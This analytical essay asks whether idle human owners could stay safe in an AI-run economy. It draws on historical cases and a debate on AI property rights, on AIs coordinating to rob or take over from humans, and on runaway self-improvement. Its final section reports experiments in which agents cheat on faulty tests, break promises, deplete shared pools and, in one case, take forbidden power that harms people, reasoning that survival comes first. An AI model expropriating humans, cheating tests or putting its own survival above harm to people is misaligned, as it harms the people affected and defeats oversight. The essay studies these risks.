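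The law helped others take the Osage's money. Federal officials could declare an Osage adult incompetent to manage money, and from 1921 they presumed that anyone with more than half Indian ancestry and no certificate of competence was incompetent. County courts appointed guardians, usually white lawyers or businessmen. An adult without a certificate could draw only $1,000 a quarter, less than a third of the income from one headright in 1923. The Library of Congress (2021) describes the guardianships as "rife with graft". A government study estimated that some 600 guardians had misappropriated $8 million by the end of 1924. The government sued about two dozen of them, and all of them settled out of court.

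In 1924, investigators for the Indian Rights Association, a reform group, described the case of Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights, worth at least $15,000 a year, from her Osage husband. Her guardian told her that she had no money and lent her a dollar or two at a time. He took her car, furniture and stove, and put a notice in the newspaper warning people not to give her credit. When her baby fell ill, she could not pay a doctor, and the baby died.

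Others killed Osage people for their headrights. On 28 May 1921 people found the bodies of two Osage, Anna Brown and Charles Whitehorn, in different parts of the county. William Hale, a rich local businessman, had arranged Brown's murder. His nephew Ernest Burkhart was married to Brown's sister Mollie, and Hale planned to kill Mollie's relatives so that their headrights would pass to her and then to Burkhart. The killers used poison, guns and a bomb. The Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* reports estimates of between 25 and several hundred murders in this period. Coroners falsified death certificates, police did not pursue most cases, and a lawyer who was helping the Osage was thrown from a train.

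Chief Bigheart's arrangement had an unintended effect. Restricted Osage could not freely sell their headrights, so a thief who wanted the whole income had to inherit it, and the surest way was to marry an Osage and outlive them. In 1925 Congress barred murderers from inheriting from their victims and stopped most non-Osage from inheriting from people with at least half Osage ancestry, but it exempted existing spouses.

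Federal agents eventually secured Hale's conviction, and he went to prison. The tribe still owns the oil and gas, and in 2011 the US government paid $380 million to settle the tribe's claims of mismanagement. But outsiders now hold about a quarter of the headrights.

The Osage case is evidence that a society can rob a marked group while other people's property stays safe. One reply to the example of American slavery was that the law had never counted enslaved people as owners. The law did count the Osage as owners, yet courts helped their neighbours rob them through guardianship. Meanwhile, oil companies kept bidding millions of dollars for leases in the same county, evidently without fearing for their own property. The federal government could have stopped the robbery, but it was far away and slow to act, and it had written some of the rules that made the robbery easy.

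### Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates

In Qatar, about one resident in nine is a citizen, and the share is similar in the United Arab Emirates. Foreigners do nearly all the work in private firms, from laying bricks to running hospitals. Most citizens who have jobs work for the state, on salaries that depend more on oil and gas revenue than on what they produce, and they also receive free schooling, health care and help with housing. Citizens do some work, but the economy would lose much less without it than without the foreigners' work.

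The foreigners are no threat to the citizens' wealth, because the citizens' governments control the police and the borders. A foreigner's right to stay usually depends on a job, and a worker who organises a strike risks deportation. In July 2024 an Emirati court gave 57 Bangladeshis long prison sentences for street protests about politics in Bangladesh. The president pardoned them in September, and the state sent them home. The workers also come from dozens of countries and mostly plan to leave. They earn more than they could at home, so they could lose from even a successful revolt.

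This arrangement protects citizens as a group, under ruling families who hold the power, but it protects individuals less well. From 2004 Qatar stripped thousands of members of one clan, the Al-Ghufran, of their citizenship, and with it their state jobs, housing and medical care. It later restored citizenship to many of them. The arrangement also does not protect citizens against a stronger neighbour. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990 and looted its central bank, and Kuwaitis recovered their state only because an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out.

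The safety of human owners would depend heavily on who guarded them. Both Gulf states employ foreigners in their armed forces, but citizens hold the senior commands, and young male citizens have had to do military service since the mid-2010s. Rulers who left all the fighting to outsiders have sometimes been overthrown by them. In 1250 the slave soldiers of Egypt's sultans killed the new sultan and took power. Owners who relied on AIs for both work and policing would be more like those sultans than like Qataris, unless they could be sure that the AIs would obey. They also couldn't deport the AIs if the AIs ran everything, including border control.

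### Retired people

Retired people live on payments from workers, savings, or both. They do useful unpaid work, such as looking after grandchildren, but few workers would lose income if retirees disappeared. They have no army and no control over who may stay in the country. Yet they are the largest and safest group of people who live without working. The economist Robin Hanson has compared future human owners with them.

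American citizens aged 65 and over vote at a higher rate than any other age group. In the 2024 presidential election, about three quarters of them voted, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24.

Workers also hope to retire, as participants in the forum exchange pointed out, but how much they gain from keeping pensions depends on their age. Suppose workers pay 10 a year until they are 65 and then receive 20 a year for 20 years. A worker of 50 has 150 left to pay and 400 to receive, and so would lose if pensions were abolished. A worker of 25 has 400 to pay and 400 to receive, and would gain from abolition if money now were worth more than money later. Pensions survive partly because older voters outnumber the young, and partly because the young would otherwise have to support their parents. An AI would have no parents to support and would never expect to draw a pension, so it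 would be worse off under the system than the worker of 25, paying 10 every year and receiving nothing.

Ephram Nestor's case shows what can happen to a pensioner who lacks the usual protections. Nestor moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid into Social Security, the public pension system, for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension of $55.60 a month. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that workers have no property right in their benefits and that Congress can change them. Congress has never dared to make much use of this power against people who can vote.

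Governments sometimes cut pensions when they run out of money, as Greece did repeatedly after 2010. When Detroit went bankrupt, most of its retired employees lost 4.5 percent of their monthly pensions, their cost-of-living increases and most of their health benefits, while retired police and firefighters kept their full basic pensions. Some of the city's financial creditors recovered less than a fifth of what they were owed. Neither the pensioners nor the creditors were working for Detroit, but charitable foundations and the state of Michigan put up hundreds of millions of dollars to spare the pensioners. Lenders to a bankrupt city attract less sympathy than its pensioners, and idle human owners with large fortunes might be treated more like the lenders.

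### Europe's landowners

Owners can lose their position without having their property seized. Millidge compares humanity to a landed aristocracy. European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling most of the governments, but a century or two later they were minor players. In some countries this happened through revolution, but in others it happened peacefully, so Millidge looks for causes other than seizure.

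One cause was that the most valuable kind of capital changed from fields to factories, railways and mines. Landowners could have invested in these, but most of the growth went to new firms, which often started with a small loan and needed little money from old families. Landlords also couldn't tell how much an industrialist would earn from a site, so they charged something like the ordinary rent and the industrialist kept the extra profit. People who run a business also know more about it than distant owners and can steer it in their own interest. Millidge expects AIs to gain capital of their own in the same ways, even if people start out owning everything.

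Over long periods, owners can lose most of their share of the economy if their wealth grows more slowly than the economy does. If a family's wealth grows by 1 percent a year after spending and the economy grows by 3 percent, after a century the family will be 2.7 times as rich and the economy 19 times as large. The family's share will have fallen by 86 percent. Shares can shrink sooner when growth is faster. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year and human wealth by 25 percent, people would have less than half of their original share after 18 years, although they would be 55 times as rich.

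Expropriation makes owners poorer immediately, whereas owners who are outgrown may live better every year while their share and influence shrink. Millidge thinks many people would be far better off than they are now. Outgrown owners end up worse off only if they need something scarce, such as land, whose price rises faster than their wealth.

Historians of British landed wealth support much of Millidge's account. W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880. Then cheap American grain arrived, wheat prices fell by more than half in twenty years, and rents fell too. According to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), British farmland was worth about four years of national income around 1700 and is now worth less than a tenth of one year's income. Total wealth is still worth several years of national income,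 but most of it is in other assets.

David Cannadine and Thomas Piketty give politics a larger role than Millidge does. In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), Cannadine describes landowners losing control of the House of Commons, then the House of Lords' power to veto laws, and then much of their wealth to taxes. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. Piketty blames war, inflation and taxation for most of the fall in the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent of Britons, from about 70 percent before the First World War to under a quarter by the 1970s.

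Governments also bought some owners out. After decades of rent strikes and violence, the British government from 1903 lent Irish tenants the money to buy their farms and paid the landlords a bonus for selling. In 1938 Parliament took over coal royalties, the payments landowners collected on every ton of coal that others dug from under their land, and compensated the landowners with fifteen years' income. Invested in government bonds, which then paid about 3.5 percent, this replaced about half of the old income. Japan's richest lords had received a little less. Neither the coal landowners nor the lords could have stopped the exchange, but both kept part of their income.

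Elsewhere governments took the land. Russia's landowners lost theirs without compensation in 1917, and the Soviet authorities in eastern Germany seized every estate above 100 hectares in 1945. Britain's landowners fared better, and the order of events there suggests how economic decline and losses to the state can combine. They first became a smaller part of the economy, then lost their hold on government, and then faced heavy taxes.

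Many heirs of the old landowners are still rich. The Duke of Westminster's family, for example, owns some of the most expensive land in London. But families who sold their estates in 1920 and are no longer rich are harder to notice, so the survivors are a poor guide to how the rest fared. Human owners in an AI economy might do better than the landowners did, because AIs that served them faithfully could find the best investments and would keep nothing for themselves. The landowners never had industrialists who worked only to make them richer. The history of landowning can't show whether people will have AIs that faithful.

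### Force and family

| Owners | Usefulness to others | Control of force | Ties to the productive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai, 1868–1880s | Small once the state had conscripts, except for those it hired | Armed, but divided and outnumbered | Many had old comrades in government | Lost over half their income by law, then sold most of their bonds |
| Osage, 1920s | Good customers, not needed for drilling | None locally | Some marriages, a few of them murderous | Robbed, dozens or more murdered; the tribe kept its title |
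| Citizens of Qatar and the UAE | Small outside government | Their rulers control police, army and borders | Few | Safe from the foreign majority, less so from their own rulers |
| Retired people in democracies | Small, apart from unpaid care | Votes | Children, and workers who expect to retire | Paid, with cuts in crises |
| British landowners | Their land was needed, but they mostly were not | Controlled Parliament, then lost it | Some married or invested in new wealth | Outgrown, then heavily taxed; many still rich |

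People evidently aren't expropriated just because they are no longer useful. Gulf citizens have lived on oil for more than half a century, and Germany has paid public pensions since the 1890s, through two world wars and several changes of regime. The samurai and the Osage both had legal title, but it was not enough to protect them. The groups that kept their incomes could control the state or vote for those who did.

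The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. All five groups were about equally useless to the people around them, so comparing them can't show how much safer they would have been with something to offer. The groups are also known for what happened to them, and people notice a massacre or an oil boom more readily than a quiet life on dividends. Nineteenth-century Britain had thousands of widows and unmarried women who lived on the interest from government bonds. They couldn't vote, and many had no powerful relatives, but the government paid them on time for generations. Members of Parliament held the same bonds, and the state wanted to be able to borrow again. Nobody has counted cases like this, and they could be far more common than the ones in the table.

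Five cases show that idle owners don't always lose their property and that the law doesn't always protect them. They don't give a probability for human owners in an AI economy, because in every case the people with force were human. The ministers who ended the samurai's stipends had grown up on stipends themselves, and a jury eventually convicted a white man of killing an Osage.

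## Could idle owners be safe without being useful?

Owners who supply nothing might still be safe if robbing them would frighten other owners. Assadi argues that AIs would spare human rentiers for this reason, as long as the AIs owned property too. In the earlier formula, this fear is part of *R*.

Assadi wants the law to let AIs earn wages, refuse work, and own land, shares and bonds. Assadi told AXRP that today's AIs wouldn't qualify, because such rights only make sense for an AI whose wants stay fairly constant across situations.

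In exchange for this protection, human owners would give up owning the AIs themselves. They would keep their land, factories and shares in companies, including AI companies. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why anyone would spend a fortune building AIs that could keep their own wages. Assadi answered that companies could train AIs to hand over much of their pay willingly, or that the law could give the builder a share.

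### Why nobody robs Alaska

Non-federal property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't take the property partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mostly because people everywhere would see that they could be next, and would work and invest less.

The seized wealth would come to about $3,000 for each of some 340 million other Americans. American households own more than $150 trillion, so if the seizure lowered the value of everything else by even 1 percent, they would lose more than they gained.

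The same calculation applies to AIs. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, AIs own the rest, and fear after a seizure lowers the value of all property by a fraction *x*. By taking everything, the AIs go from 1 − *h* to 1 − *x*, so they gain only if *x* is smaller than *h*. Alaska's *h* is below 1 percent, so even a small fall in property values is enough to protect it. If humans owned 60 percent of the world's wealth, AIs would profit from robbing them unless property lost at least 60 percent of its value. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest it. Fear would therefore protect human owners best once they held only a small part of the total, and they would need some other protection until then.

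Nobody knows how large *x* would be. Assadi's main evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the government took over industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 percent of their population. But Russia was also coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks attacked almost everybody's property at once. Robbing a single marked group may frighten others much less. Oil companies kept bidding for leases in Osage County while the Osage were robbed by their neighbours.

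The example of Alaska can't settle the question either, because Alaskans are useful as well as weak. They sell oil and fish to the rest of the country. Filan added that they would resist to some extent, and that Americans from other states can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place.

Assadi doesn't think AIs would need human feelings about ownership to respect property. Hunter-gatherers mostly expect a hunter to share the kill, and they ridicule, shun and sometimes murder one who won't, so respect for private property can't be a fixed human instinct. Assadi calls it a focal point, meaning a rule that many parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. AIs could adopt such a rule for the same reason people did. The hunter-gatherer example is a little awkward for idle owners, though, because the rule those groups coordinate on is to take from whoever has the most.

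### Drawing the line at usefulness

Filan mainly doubted that robbing idle owners would make AIs worry about their own property. AIs could take property only from those doing no useful work, so an AI that was useful, even if less useful than others, would have nothing to fear.

Assadi replied with an example of three kinds of AI, here called weak, middling and strong. All three have work today, but the weak ones will one day be obsolete and live on savings, as humans already do. A rule that the useless lose their property would be bad for anyone who expects to become useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak AI's share of the property taken from humans would be worth 3, and that its savings at the end of its working life will be worth 40 in today's terms. Joining the robbery would then leave it worse off if that raised its own chance of being robbed later by more than 7.5 percentage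 points.

This works only if AIs keep replacing each other after they have replaced people. Filan thought that plausible, but pointed out that progress might eventually stop, and the last and best AIs would then never be replaced. Assadi suggested that fashions would still change, so the AIs best at making one popular toy would lose their work when children wanted a different one, but admitted that this was very speculative.

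Assadi also asked why people couldn't keep upgrading to avoid obsolescence if AIs could. Filan answered that engineers can record how they trained an AI and can design it to be easy to modify, while nobody designed the human brain for that. Assadi thinks people might still keep upgrading for a long time, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Upgrading would be a way for owners to stop being idle, so it doesn't help those who stay as they are.

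Filan doubted that AIs would want to retire if they could go on working, since people retire because they get old and tired, and a company building a worker would try not to give it a wish to stop. Assadi agreed that the argument shouldn't depend on AIs wanting to retire. Robin Hanson does expect retirement among "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that a typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a person and would need to retire after roughly a century of its own experience, or about a month of calendar time. Ems would therefore have a good reason to respect the savings of retired people, though AIs that don't wear out would have less reason to.

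Filan then applied the argument to people. If fear of being next makes the strong spare the weak, people should treat pigs better so that AIs will one day treat people well. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone else's rights, and that most people have never thought about being at the mercy of AIs, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Assadi also wondered about becoming vegetarian again. Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, although they know the argument best. But one person's diet has almost no effect on what AIs will do, so their eating meat is only weak evidence about how AIs would reason when a great deal of property was at stake.

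### Strikes and copies

Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate to rob humans, because weaker AIs might respond with a general strike or at least demand more pay. Filan imagined a workforce with no humans, in which the strongest AIs made up 60 percent and weaker AIs 40 percent.

Whether a strike by the weaker AIs would deter the strongest from taking the human owners' income depends on how much more the weaker AIs add to output than they earn. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, of which the strongest AIs receive 50, the weaker ones 40 and human owners 10. The strongest take the owners' 10, and the weaker ones stop work in protest. If the weaker AIs had been adding the 40 they earned, output falls to 60 and the strongest keep all of it, which is more than the 50 they received before. The strongest lose only if the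 weaker AIs had been adding more than 50. In Restrepo's model of the labour market, workers whom a machine can replace earn just what they add, and strikes by such workers have little power.

Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could also kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the same computers. In the example, output could then return to 100, and all of it would belong to the strongest AIs. Human conquerors, such as the Americans who conquered Alaska, could not fill the land they took with copies of themselves.

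Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs that saw an attack coming could wreck their own machines and leave nothing to steal. Assadi also argued that small, cheap AIs may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs. If so, the strongest AIs would have to build new ones to replace those they killed. Filan accepted the point about small AIs but thought valuable computers might become much better protected. Neither could say which side would have the advantage. In the example, wrecking the machines would not deter the strongest AIs, because they would still have 60.

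### A country to retire in

Hanson made an earlier case for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. When he asked a class what sort of robots they would want in future, most students wanted weak, stupid ones that would be easy to kill. Researchers at a workshop that week mostly wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something. He wrote that someone who had to move to another country would want friends, cheap goods, people who valued their skills, and protection from theft and violence, and wouldn't look for a country full of sickly people or choose one by its answers to a survey of values.

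While robots are about as capable as people, choosing which robots to live among resembles choosing immigrants to work with. Once robots are far more capable, it is more like choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect property. Hanson expected this to work if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people. The world would be rich enough that even a modest retirement income would buy a comfortable life.

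The comparison leaves out that real retirees abroad can go home if their new country turns on them, and that their own government may complain on their behalf. Idle human owners would have nowhere else to go. This makes Hanson's condition about shared law important, because a separate law for humans would be easy to change without affecting anything the robots relied on.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, explains how shared law could protect the weak without any kindness. Everyone in a large group commits to siding with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over a majority in secret, and each person they approach has a reason to report them. A participant in the 2026 forum exchange pointed out that even successful robbers would then have to fear each other.

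The reply also accepts an objection raised in the forum discussion under MIRI's post, that robbers can stop fearing each other when it is clear who the victims are. It adds that the robbers then don't need to conspire, because each can guess which side the others will take.

A boundary between AIs and humans would suit robbers better than Filan's boundary between useful and useless parties. Any AI might become useless some day, but it can't become human, so a weak AI with large savings could support a law against human property that could never be used against it. Assadi's point about obsolescence doesn't apply to this boundary.

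Like the defender of property law in that discussion, Assadi doubts that AIs would unite along the line between humans and AIs, but thinks that denying AIs rights would sharpen it, as slavery did in Haiti, where the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. The reply to Hanson recommends blurring the line with many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, friendships and trade across it, and the same laws for everyone from the start. These measures are easier to arrange early, while people still influence the laws.

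A reader of Hanson's post asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law couldn't also give them kind values. Hanson later addressed a similar proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers, for AIs that provably keep certain benign values and pass them on to any AIs they create. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, he answered that even attempting such a proof would take strict controls, and that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under contract, to preserve particular loyalties. That may suit owners who still have money and courts, but their contracts need the same protection as their property.

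### Where the argument runs out

Assadi accepts that a single AI far stronger than everyone else would have no reason to worry about who was next. It could take everything and do all the work itself. Such an AI could emerge if AI software improved itself very quickly. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that Assadi describes, this depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement gives AI researchers enough extra capacity to speed up the next. Assadi put the chance that *r* had been above 1 in recent years at perhaps 50 percent, but the chance of runaway improvement at only 5 to 10 percent, because the AIs would be limited to the chips they had and would have to produce their own data.

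A society of AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly would be just as dangerous. Its members could credibly promise one another to rob humans once and never again. Assadi doubts that AIs will manage this. Rational parties fail to agree when each has secrets or when they can't commit to their future behavior, and neural networks are too opaque for an AI to prove its intentions by revealing its internal workings. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but any of them might hide a flaw in it.

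Assadi argues that superior coordination short of that doesn't usually lead to robbery. Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he could never understand its legal and software systems. But a government stronger than Amazon would punish the theft, and the cart is hardly worth stealing. Human owners would need the equivalent of that government.

Assadi worries most about the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. According to Assadi, its small population gradually lost much of its technology and had no authorities with whom the Europeans who arrived around 1800 could negotiate. Settlers killed many Tasmanians, and the colonial government removed the survivors to a small island, where most of them died. Assadi thinks idle owners would be safer because people and AIs would have started out in one system of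 property and dealt with each other for years before the gap between them grew so wide.

Some of this history is more discouraging than Assadi allows. From 1830 the colony's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, did negotiate with the surviving Tasmanians, and some 200 of them went to Flinders Island. They had someone to bargain with, but no court or ally that could make the colony treat them well afterwards. (Assadi also describes the Tasmanians as nearly extinct, but thousands of people in Tasmania today identify as Aboriginal, many of them descended from women who lived with European seal hunters.)

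The Cherokee in Georgia were much closer to Assadi's hopeful case. They had adopted American farming and a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their land. The government drove them out in 1838 anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason not to trust American treaties, and the wars that followed were expensive. People who resembled the victims took the expulsion as a warning, but white farmers evidently went on buying land without fearing that they would be next.

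Fear may also fail to prevent smaller seizures. President Thomas Jefferson planned to teach tribes intensive farming and then acquire the land they no longer needed, perhaps nine tenths of what they held, through partly forced sales. Assadi told AXRP that this was economically rational, though not necessarily just. A rational AI might likewise leave human owners with a tenth of their wealth, through a deal that looked enough like a purchase to avoid alarming everyone else.

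Filan also warned that one theft makes the next more likely. Even if robbing humans were never quite worthwhile, each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tried would be 39 percent, and with 1,000 it would be over 99 percent. Assadi hopes that AIs would police each other, as the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land, but Filan pointed out that nobody had been in a position to police President Jackson.

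Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Losing property is a smaller disaster than extinction or enslavement, so it must be more likely.

### If the AIs simply obey

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes a scenario in which a government takes the shareholders' property and the AIs keep working as before. Obedient AIs wouldn't strike, and because they have no savings or plans to retire, the seizure wouldn't make them worry that they could be next.

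In an AI economy, a seizure of property could frighten only people, and the government would no longer need most people's work or investment. The officials who carried out the seizure would have their own savings to worry about, but this may not stop them. Alexei Rykov directed Soviet industry during War Communism and later headed the government, and Stalin had him shot in 1938.

Filan argued that if companies can train AIs to give away their wages, they can also train them to leave people alone, so property rights for AIs seem unnecessary. Assadi answered that training would protect people at first and property rights would protect them later. The first AIs would be easy to align with their makers' wishes, but later ones would drift away from those wishes as people and AIs copied and altered them. By then, humans would want a legal system that AIs had their own reasons to keep. This doesn't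 answer Borretti, whose government would strike while its AIs were still obedient.

### Resistance and affection

Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, thinks that humans who couldn't win a fight against AIs might still inflict serious losses on them, as many insurgents have done to stronger opponents. Filan noted that a more valuable AI economy would give humans more to damage, although AIs might also be much better at guarding it.

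A threat to fight back would probably protect people's lives better than their shares. People fight hardest when they face death or hunger, and a government or a group of AIs that took only large fortunes would give most people little reason to fight. Someone who owned no shares would have even less reason to take risks for those who did. Threats could also weaken Assadi's argument, which depends on AIs seeing humans as fellow members of a system that respects property. Assadi was not at all optimistic about what would happen to humans who attacked AIs.

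AIs might instead spare people because they cared about them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another reply to Hanson, argues that this would be far better than trade under law, since AIs that wanted above all to please people would give them much more than AIs that only traded with them. Assadi believes that Claude, Anthropic's AI, already loves humans about as much as people love dogs. Filan replied that Claude's affection is little evidence about other companies' AIs. Assadi agreed, but took Claude's affection as evidence that developers know how to produce it, at least in AIs at the level of early 2026.

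An AI could care about people without respecting their property rights. A kind AI might conclude that a billionaire's fortune would do more good if it went to a million poor people. Ordinary owners could be better off under such an AI than under one that strictly enforced every property right. Filan also worried that an AI trained to think a great deal about human values might come to hate some humans, whereas one that only wanted money for paperclips would have no reason to. Assadi found this plausible but didn't believe it.

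### How AI agents behave now

Experiments can show whether today's AI agents restrain themselves when a weaker party can't stop them, and how they react when another agent breaks a rule. They can't yet show how AIs with savings of their own would treat helpless owners.

Economists use the dictator game to study how people treat the powerless. One player divides some money, and the other has no say. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which gives the game to AI models, explains that any gift must come from something like generosity or fairness, because the giver gets nothing for it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) lets players read each other's strategies, so a dictator can choose to share only with recipients who would have shared in the dictator's place. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 read two strategies of this kind, written in plain English, and concluded that the dictator should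 share.

Of these experiments, this version comes closest to protecting idle owners, because a recipient needs neither power nor anything to sell. But the recipient has to show what it would have done as dictator. People can't display their strategies as text that others can trust, and the way they treat pigs, which are in their power, would probably count against them.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of the same AI model a shared pool worth $120. The game lasted up to 12 rounds. In each round, three copies, the "peasants", could take up to $30 each, and then the fourth, the "king", could take any amount of what was left. Whatever remained doubled before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Each player earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind.

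The king needed the pool, but it didn't need the peasants, because the pool refilled by itself. If all four players take $15 a round, the pool always recovers, and each earns $20 a round, or $240 over the whole game. A king who takes everything the peasants have left in the first round earns $25 and nothing after that. But in the last round the king has no future income to protect, and taking everything earns $25 instead of $20.

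When the players had equal power, five of the six models that Borah describes in most detail sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. When one player was king, only GPT-4o did so every time. OpenAI's o3 did so in two of five runs, and the other four models never did. GPT-5, which had always succeeded among equals, lasted fewer than four rounds on average with a king. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that lasted all 12 rounds, the king took little early on and a large share in the final round.

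Most of the failed kings were hurting themselves, so their conduct is evidence of poor judgement as much as greed, and newer models may judge better. The successful kings are more relevant to idle owners. Their restraint, like that of Olson's settled bandit, lasted only while it benefited them. Borah also cites an experiment by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models tended to avoid paying to punish free riders. A society of AIs that enforced property law on each other would need members willing to punish violators at a loss to themselves.

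AI agents also often break promises when doing so has no consequences. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models into six simple games. Each model was told it had publicly announced a certain move, then chose its real move in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases. When they could gain by harming the group, they did so 38 percent of the time. But the researchers had assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise their own payoff. The models also played only once, so they had no reputation to lose, whereas Assadi's argument is about agents that expect to meet again.

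The agents in a test by the company Andon Labs did deal with each other repeatedly. Three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, an average of $11,182, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals. These were deals to keep prices high, so breaking them would benefit customers. In an earlier version, Futurism reports, a Claude model sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. That is hard bargaining rather than theft, but it doesn't suggest much concern for parties in a weak position.

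Scarcity can make AI agents more willing to harm people. In a simulation from *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four agents drew power from a shared battery. When it ran out, all four turned in the same turn to a forbidden electricity grid, even though taking power from it harmed people. One agent reasoned that this was "ethically questionable" but that survival came first. If AIs ran short of energy, human owners of power stations would be in a similar position to the people in the simulation.

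The most direct evidence on whether rule-breaking spreads comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write code that passed several tests, but one test was faulty, and they could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents saw a record showing that a teammate had cheated and that the work had counted as accepted, 94 percent of them cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

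This supports Filan's fear of a chain reaction and part of Assadi's case, because a seizure is only worth fearing if it leads to others. But to protect owners, AIs must foresee the spread and prevent the first seizure, and the agents in these experiments mostly joined in. However, they had no property at risk, and cheating on a faulty test has no obvious victim who might make them worry about being next.

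Vaid also tested ways of stopping the spread. Telling agents that an audit had later reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 percent to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who saw the rejected work cheated anyway. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the earlier cheat, and 82 percent cheated if the record showed it as accepted. If seizures of property spread in the same way, a court that ordered the return of stolen shares a year later might do much less good than AIs that objected on the day of the seizure.

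The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid mentions another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so neither company's models are consistently more honest.
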